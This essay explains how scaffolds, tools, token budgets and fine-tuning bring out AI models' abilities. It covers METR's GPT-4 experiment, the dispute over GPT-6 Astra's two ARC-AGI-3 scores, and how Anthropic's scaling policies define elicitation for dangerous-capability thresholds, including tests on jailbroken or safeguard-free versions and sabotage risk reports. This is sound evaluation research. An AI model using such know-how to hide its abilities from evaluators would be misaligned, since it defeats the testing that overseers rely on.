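| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: a web browser for answering questions | over 13 | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Prompting: solved examples | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Scaffolding: an agent that explores several lines of action | over 10 on programming problems | none | about 80× |
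| Choice of solution: a verifier | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Data: explanations written by a larger model | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1× |

Davidson and colleagues warn against trusting any single figure. They ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have picked tests that favored their own methods. Some comparisons involved models from different families, and others large models that had trained on too little text for their size. A large gain may also mean only that extra training hardly helps on that test. By the trend method, fine-tuning on cleaned-up science papers and taking a majority vote was equivalent to using 1.2 million times as much compute on one mathematics benchmark, which they found implausible. The measure also does not work for many agents, because no amount of training lets a model run code or browse the web without a tool to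 do it. The LessWrong post *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to extrapolate from these estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient.

The compute-equivalent gain measures how much an enhancement helps, but not whether the improvement came from the model's latent ability. Giving a model a calculator could produce the same gain as a prompt that gets it to do the sums itself.

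### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, a research organisation formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2024 it published an experiment that separates the effects of training from those of scaffolding. The experiment used 195 tasks of moderate difficulty, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple website, estimating quantities and answering science questions with a browser. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents.

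METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in nearly the same scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code in a loop. The pretrained version, which got an example of how an agent behaves, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points).

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and organising the model's reasoning. With the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38% (±6 points), but the increase was not statistically significant.

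| What changed | What stayed the same | Success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | simple scaffold | 5% → 30% |
| METR's tools, prompts and choice of actions | June 2023 weights | 30% → 38% |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR took this as some evidence that dramatic further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent.

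Both gains are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the pretrained model, so 5% is probably too low. It also chose tasks on which its agents were likely to differ, which may have exaggerated the gaps. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and didn't try several obvious techniques, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than 8 points. Post-training also changes the weights, so the first gain may come partly from teaching the model new skills as well as eliciting existing ones.

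METR also tried two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. With the same model, both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple loop, so a poor scaffold can hide an ability that the model shows with a simple one.

### Changing only the scaffold

Later comparisons of scaffolds on the same weights give different estimates of how much the choice matters. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reported scores for GPT-4o on a software-repair benchmark range from 23.2% with one scaffold to 38.8% with another. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace, who fixed the analysis plan in advance and compared five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed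 ten of 15 retail customer-service tasks in one scaffold and six in another, but it attempted each task only once, so much of the difference could be chance.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which three openly available models each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command still running after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds.

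Scaffolds can matter more than the last figure suggests, because a success-or-failure score produces small percentages even when the averages differ noticeably. If a model solved 50% of the tasks with one scaffold and 60% with another, the difference would explain only about 1% of the variation. One of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The choice of scaffold still mattered less than the choice of model, and far less than the choice of task.

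An average can also hide changes in which tasks a system solves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold often affects success on particular tasks even when no scaffold is better overall. It also measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, with results from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing scientific results. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. If a model solves half of the tasks with one scaffold and the other half with a second, the two sets of results together show that it can solve every task. But counting the better result for each task requires repeated runs, because otherwise lucky successes will be counted as abilities.

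Some improvements come from removing parts of a scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. It is hard to see how removing tools could have given the model a new ability, so the extra tools were probably a distraction. This makes it one of the clearer cases of a scaffold masking an ability.

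Developers also train models to work in many scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold may matter less for recent models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, says that the model's performance remained robust across eight scaffold configurations and attributes this to training data with varied tools and formats. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the scaffold had only a modest effect on the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.2's work on investment-banking tasks, but still had a large effect on how long the work took.

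### How long the model may work

METR's agents in 2024 stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but recent models can benefit from far more. In early 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular gave agents much higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its computer-security tasks became solvable only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

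With a limit of 50 million tokens, these runs cost only about $10 each on average and never more than $60. But when each doubling of the token limit brings the same gain, further gains soon become expensive. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

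AISI later estimated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon. Here, that is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the most capable models had a horizon of about two hours on security tasks with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau in performance as budgets grew.

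A bigger budget alone gives the model no information about the task. Newer models also gained more from it than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use the extra time is in the weights. However, AISI says it can't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Its scaffold kept the agents going by compressing their earlier work to fit within the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

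An agent learns from its surroundings while it works. It can run a program, see an error and correct it, and a longer run gives it more of this feedback. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their work in this way. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. More tokens don't always help in programming either. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one, because failing agents kept going.

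An agent can use its budget for one long attempt or many short ones, and many short attempts raise the chance of a lucky success, as in pass@k. Luck is less of a worry in security tasks where the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The agent is very unlikely to guess the string and can usually tell when it has found it.

### What published studies leave out

If results depend this much on tools and budgets, anyone who claims that "AI can't do" something needs to specify which system failed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked whether academic papers provide this information. Their audit, first released in May and revised in September, used a language model to search 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, programming and education.

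Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best one at the time of testing, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The typical gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most papers don't report when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the typical gap was 3.52 points. They found a gap under every assumption they tried, but its size is much less certain.

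The papers gave few details about their testing conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of them. Of those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% reported whether it had access to any. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

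Researchers may have given a model tools without mentioning them in the paper, so the audit is more direct evidence of poor reporting than of poor elicitation. It also doesn't show how many results would change with a better setup. Papers with negative conclusions did not test models that were significantly more outdated than those in papers with positive ones, although one might expect this if outdated models explained most reported failures.

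Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the possible loss with a programming benchmark, where a score of 80.8% falls to 9.9% after nine successive downgrades to the setup. This drop does not measure under-elicitation, because several of the downgrades also replace the model with an older or different one, and six of the nine are estimates interpolated from other results. They also cite METR's work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but METR's 2024 experiment found that the two mattered about equally, and only if OpenAI's post-training counts as elicitation.

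### Capability overhang

People who expect large gains from better elicitation often speak of a "capability overhang". The term is related to "hardware overhang", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) for computing power that is already plentiful when someone finds the software to exploit it. It isn't clear who first applied the idea to capabilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped popularise the term around 2022 by arguing that existing models could do much more than anyone had discovered.

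The phrase "capability overhang" now has several meanings. The one closest to Clark's is undiscovered abilities in released models. Others use the phrase for the gap between what AI products can do and what most customers do with them, though those abilities may be well known. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to forecast the overhang as the difference in performance between a base model and the same model with later enhancements. This difference can be measured, but it includes every gain from a new tool.

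The claim that released models have undiscovered abilities is testable only if it specifies the tasks, the kinds of help allowed and the budget. A good test would apply methods developed after a model's release to its original weights, using tasks on which the best methods available at release fail. The tasks would need to be new, so that engineers couldn't build the answers into the scaffold. The old and new methods would also need the same budget if the claim is that people had used the model badly rather than too little.

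Existing results meet only some of these conditions. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 scaffold with which GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on programming problems. But GPT-4 had only a basic prompt with solved examples, and the scaffold used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Goemans and colleagues cite a newer method that combines many attempts and raised Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to the level of much stronger reasoning models. Both results show that released models could perform better than they had in ordinary use. AISI's results suggest a limit, since older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did.

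*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes a broader claim, close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training mostly extracts what earlier training put into a model. It compares this to Formula 1 teams improving the same car throughout a season. In its example, the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 when its developers improved the post-training and left pretraining mostly unchanged. This shows how much an existing model can improve with training that takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from the earlier training.

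### Old ability or new system

Suppose engineers build a scaffold in 2026 that gets a 2025 model to do something it had never done before. One view is that the model could do it all along, since its weights haven't changed. The best evidence for this view would be a weaker model failing in the same scaffold. That would show that the scaffold and its tools weren't enough by themselves, so the stronger model must have contributed something already in its weights in 2025. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements help only when the model is large enough.

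On the opposing view, the engineers made a new system, and the ability belongs to that system. The stronger model failed without the scaffold and the weaker one failed with it, so the swap shows only that both parts were necessary. Vetter would say that the model and the scaffold have a joint potentiality, like the key and the door. Big Sleep, for example, a Google system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. The model chose what to examine, but the debugger supplied facts about the running program that the model might not have worked out from the code.

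Goemans and colleagues use terms that fit both views. They call these improvements "non-model gains", which suggests that the scaffold or the extra computation supplies them, but they also write about developers eliciting their models' capabilities. One of their categories clearly favours the view that the gains come from outside the model. If a government gives a model a secret list of software vulnerabilities, the system can attack computers that the model could not have attacked alone, and the information needed was never in the weights. A longer time limit is at the other extreme, because it adds no information about the task.

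Most scaffolds fall between these cases, and what they contain matters more than how complicated they are. A loop with a command line is the same for every task, so if it succeeds on a wide range of new problems, the skill is probably in the weights. A scaffold that divides one benchmark's problems into the right steps supplies some of the reasoning itself. Engineers can test how much a scaffold contributes by using it on unfamiliar tasks and by removing its parts one at a time. These tests don't settle which parts to count as the model, which people also dispute in the case of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

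Someone assessing the risk of misuse can partly avoid that choice. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. The answer covers scaffolds and tools that such a person could build or download, whatever deserves the credit for the result. But it also depends on methods that people may discover after the developer finishes testing, so METR recommends adding a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that the base model limits what a scaffold can achieve, since many of the most impressive systems use the strongest models available. They reply that scaffolds let more people reach dangerous levels of ability below that limit, even if scaffolds don't raise it.

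## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests, published two results for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold, or "harness", and 99.9% in another. The weights were the same both times, so people disagreed about which score was really the model's.

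### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and makes one move by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game's first level is easy so that players can learn the basic moves, and later levels combine several rules.

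The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it finished.

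To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and took roughly the median number of moves among those who completed each level. It kept only games that at least two people finished, so its report that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. *momom2's shortform* calls the method "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to guarantee high human scores. This objection affects comparisons between Astra and people, but not the gap between Astra's two scores, which use the same baseline.

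### What changed between the two tests

In the Standard harness, every company's models get the same minimal interface. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model has to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features OpenAI designed. One preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The other, compaction, condenses a conversation when it gets too long.

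*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains why these features might matter. At the time, the official harness discarded private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out the game afresh each time. It could still see past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit, and some levels take people around 50 moves. Turning on both features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

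Astra's weights, the games, the permitted moves and the scoring were the same in both tests, and ARC Prize didn't give Astra a way to run code in either. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code through a harness called PRO-LONG. Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners, and ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores are percentages on games that it doesn't publish.

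| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%. On games the model solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

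In the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% at the lowest setting. It should have had little private reasoning to preserve there, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from compaction. However, ARC Prize doesn't average scores over repeated runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

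### What people said about the scores

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two changed settings that don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW admits that its earlier coverage made the same mistake. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

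OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a tentative post from launch day, Gary Marcus (2026) found Astra impressive but thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were.

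Because OpenAI had changed several figures around the launch, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused it of "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. On ARC-AGI-3, a draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort, whereas 99.9% is its score at high effort. Choosing the best effort level added little here, since the Provider Adapter scores were all above 96%, but choosing the harness made a much bigger difference.

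Astra may be able to solve nearly all the games, with the Standard harness masking this ability as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Or Astra's own score may be 62.7%, with the software supplying the rest. TNW leans towards the second view, since it says that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model.

A third view is that scores belong only to systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. OpenAI comes close to this view when it warns that tests rarely measure models in isolation. The Standard harness is also software, and it determines what Astra can remember, so the 62.7% score doesn't measure the weights alone either. ARC Prize's original rules allowed for tools that a company might run behind its interface. If OpenAI had made its two memory features a permanent part of what runs behind its interface, testers would have had no separate harness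 to argue about.

### Whether the harness was built for the games

A harness can contain its designers' solution to the test. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The designers had evidently found a strategy that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% doesn't show that Opus 4.6 has a general ability to learn new games.

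The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for playing the games. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. It turned them on after studying why Sol failed at these games, but the same features would help with any long task. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every user of a company's interface. He accepts that this may make comparisons between companies less equal, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

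Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW reports that any developer can use its features. Both may be right. Anyone who builds on OpenAI's models can turn the features on, but a rival company can't attach them to its own model and would have to provide its own equivalents. This restriction makes the adapter less suitable for ranking companies, but it doesn't suggest that the adapter solved the games.

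Sol's result is better evidence on that point, because Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features. The features alone therefore can't account for Astra's score. The comparison is inexact because Sol played the public games and Astra played the unpublished ones, and ARC Prize has described the public games as easier in one document and harder in another. But when ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it expects scores on the two sets to agree within 15 points. Sol's and Astra's scores differ by over 60 points, so most of the gap must come from differences between the models.

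Other harnesses can now get similar scores from other models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Opus 5 used Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, to search a log of the game and to write and run 734 programs. The developers reported the score themselves, and their harness borrows from PRO-LONG, whose makers had helped test ARC-AGI-3 before its release. The result shows what Opus 5 can do with code and a searchable record, but it is weaker evidence than Astra's 99.9% of what a model can do without tools.

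### Whether the model was trained with it

OpenAI says it trains its models in conversations that keep their private reasoning, and that it summarises conversations that grow too long. It wrote this in July, before Astra's release, but there is no obvious reason to think it trained Astra differently. If it trained Astra the same way, the Standard harness put Astra in an unfamiliar situation in which its earlier reasoning kept disappearing. A low score there would then be weak evidence that Astra can't learn the games, because the unfamiliar situation could also have lowered the score.

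But training with an aid doesn't make everything the aid does part of the learner's ability. Someone who learns to type with software that corrects her spelling may still be unable to spell. To judge whether an ability is the model's own, we also have to know what the aid supplies. Preserved reasoning supplies only what the model worked out earlier, whereas a spelling corrector supplies the correct spellings itself. The written steps of a chain of thought seemed to belong to the model for the same reason that preserved reasoning does.

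This makes the masking view the most plausible answer to whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The comparison with people also supports it, because ARC Prize's testers had no notepad or code interpreter but remembered their reasoning between moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The Standard harness is still useful for measuring whether a model can select and write down the information it will need later. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's notes were already unusually precise, and it invented a compact code for recording positions and plans. OpenAI is introducing a feature in Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. The lower score is the relevant one for judging how well Astra works from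 notes alone.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, Astra would get credit for the higher score. Both harnesses would count as background under their fixed-point rule, because testers can swap one for the other. Reliable success in either harness is enough.

### A scaffold around other companies' models

The high score of Johan Land's system is harder to credit to a model, because Land built a scaffold around other companies' models rather than training his own. In February 2026, the system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

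The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at its highest effort setting, for $1.90 per puzzle. If that was the best score of any model Land's system called, the scaffold added 20 points. But a system that calls several models can also gain by combining their different strengths, so the 20 points wouldn't measure an ability hidden in any one of them.

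According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best systems in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition proposed solutions, checked them and tried again. They could check a solution against the solved examples in each puzzle, because a rule that gets the examples wrong can't be right. The models still had to come up with the right rule, but this loop gave them a method and a test for rejecting answers.

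Land's scaffold is therefore harder to count as part of a model than the Provider Adapter is. He built it for ARC-AGI-2, and the companies presumably hadn't trained their models to work inside it. It is more natural to credit the 72.9% to his system, although the models must have been able to produce most of the right answers at least some of the time.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. It matters to their argument that Otto always has the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts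 its contents automatically.

The Provider Adapter meets similar conditions, since Astra's earlier reasoning is available at every move without a search. Land's scaffold was connected to other companies' models only while his system was running, so the argument gives much less reason to count the scaffold as part of those models. Oddly, Astra is more like Inga when it uses the Provider Adapter and most like Otto when it runs in the Standard harness, where it loses its private reasoning and has to rely on notes.

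Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a reliable connection to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinker. A pencil doesn't do mathematics, even if a mathematician always works with one. By the same reasoning, a server that stores Astra's thoughts and returns them at the next move isn't part of Astra, however dependable it is.

This objection seems right about the server, but it doesn't support crediting the software with the extra 37 points, because a server that only stores and returns reasoning didn't work out any game's rules.

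It is less clear whether the gain from compaction reflects Astra's own capability, because writing a good summary requires judging what will matter later. If Astra writes the summary, that judgement is its own, but if OpenAI uses a separate model, part of the gain comes from that model. This matters most at the lowest effort setting, where compaction may have produced most of the gain.

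## How safety frameworks define a capability

Developers have to decide how closely to guard a model without agreement on whose ability a score reflects. Some have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of their most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, these frameworks cover how and when the developer will test for dangerous capabilities, and how the results affect decisions about development and release. They usually call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability.

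Suppose a framework sets its threshold at success on 50% of a set of tasks. A new model scores 30% with a plain prompt, 45% in a good scaffold, and 60% in the same scaffold after fine-tuning. Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which score counts, so the framework also needs a rule for how thoroughly evaluators must try to elicit the capability. Without that rule, a model could look safer than others only because its developer tested it less thoroughly.

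Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that second rule in two ways since 2023, and its current policy has no such rule.

### A price, then an attacker

Anthropic (2023) included capabilities that appear only after elicitation in its safety thresholds. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous biological materials. A model reached level 3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate without human help, which meant succeeding on 50% of a list of tasks. It also reached level 3 if evaluators could get it to do either for under 1% of what it had cost to train. They could use fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting, and were to choose the best techniques they knew of.

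If the model in the example cost $100 million to train, this rule allows just under $1 million for elicitation. Fine-tuning that costs $200,000 and raises the score to 60% puts the model over the threshold. If the same improvement costs $3 million, only the 45% score counts, and the model stays under the threshold. Harding and Sharadin also considered how little computation fine-tuning needs, but they used it as evidence about what the original model could already do. Under Anthropic's rule, any ability that can be elicited for less than the spending limit counts, with no need for that inference.

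One drawback is that the limit grows with the developer's budget. If a training run costs ten times as much, the rule allows ten times as much elicitation, even though the people who might misuse the model have no more money.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in October 2024 replaced the percentage with a standard based on what a realistic attacker could do. Evaluators had to show that researchers with enough resources to "extrapolate to realistic attackers" couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that someone might steal the weights or jailbreak the model (use prompts to get around its safeguards), so the policy required tests on a version without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could obscure an ability. Evaluators also had to consider how much scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting could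 improve an attacker's results. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

Under this rule, the model in the example is over the threshold if a realistic attacker could do the fine-tuning. The policy gives no budget, but a footnote describes the relevant techniques as those available to a "moderately resourced group" without confidential information or a large amount of custom infrastructure. Such a group could probably afford $200,000, so the model would be over the threshold.

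The 2024 policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely accessible techniques advanced surprisingly fast. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as over the threshold, even if no test had put it there. For example, if evaluators measure 45% in the scaffold, below the 50% threshold, but never try fine-tuning, they would struggle to argue that ordinary fine-tuning won't add five points.

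Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the old numbers. Specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science of evaluation was too immature to support the other number in the 2023 rules, a 6× buffer in scale between a tested model and the threshold. The company had also found the old rules hard to follow. In a review of its first year, it reported that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (taking the best of several answers). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. But chain-of-thought prompting had been public since 2022 and takes almost no effort, so a generous budget for elicitation evidently doesn't guarantee that evaluators will use even the easiest methods.

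### No rule at all

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the elicitation wording of 2024. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, mentions elicitation only in its history of past changes. It says that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

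The policy relies on written argument instead. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence about what its models can do. In some cases, an outside reviewer must judge the reasoning, and reviewers should know how evaluations can mislead. A reviewer could object that the evaluators hadn't tried fine-tuning, but the policy sets no minimum standard for elicitation that would require it.

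The current thresholds still involve an imagined attacker, as in 2024, because they describe who would use the model. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. These descriptions specify who must be able to get the result, but not how long those people may spend trying or whether they may fine-tune the model.

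A model meets a further threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy puts at within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic would look for a doubling of the rate of progress, observed or expected. An observed doubling is evidence of ability that needs no special elicitation, since people are already using the models to produce it, but for the same reason it gives little warning.

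The table compares the versions, with guidelines from METR, the testing organisation, in the last column.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) | METR (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who might do the eliciting? | no one in particular | realistic attackers, who may have stolen the weights | users named in some thresholds | users, thieves, the developer's staff |
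| With which methods? | the best known, including fine-tuning | scaffolds, fine-tuning, expert prompting | not specified | basic fine-tuning, the best available scaffold and tools |
| At what cost? | under 1% of training cost | what a realistic attacker could afford | no limit set | moderate effort |
| When do evaluators look again? | every three months | after six months of new methods, or a 4× increase in effective compute | a report every three to six months, with extra ones for some new models | no fixed interval |
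| What margin for later gains? | 6× in scale | informal forecasts and some headroom | not specified | one that evaluators declare sufficient |
| Are safeguards on? | of little relevance, if cheap fine-tuning can remove them | off | not specified | refusals don't count as inability |

Effective compute is Anthropic's combined measure of the computation used in training and improvements in training methods.

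In the invented example, the model crosses the threshold under the 2023 rule if the fine-tuning was cheap enough, and under the 2024 rule if an attacker could do the same. The current policy does not settle the question, and the 60% would be evidence for Anthropic to weigh in its next Risk Report. Crossing a threshold also has fewer automatic consequences than it used to. The thresholds are now part of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

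In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic applied the older rule to a model that came close to one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But it also said, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (the reports that accompany each release), that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore prepared part of the case it would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold, without having to decide exactly where the model stood.

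### Which failures to forgive

Evaluators can use an imagined attacker as a standard, but they still need a procedure for meeting it. METR's guidelines offer one intended to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work themselves.

Evaluators first divide the tasks into a development set, which they may study, and a test set, which they keep for the end. The procedure is then:

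1. Fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and give it the best available scaffold.
2. Run it on the development set and find the main causes of failure.
3. Fix what can be fixed, by training or by improving the scaffold, and repeat until all the major causes are gone, or the five biggest are gone and new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the model on the test set.
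5. Correct some of the remaining failures and leave the others as they are.

The test set guards against engineers who build the answers into a scaffold, as the designers of one ARC-AGI-3 harness may have done.

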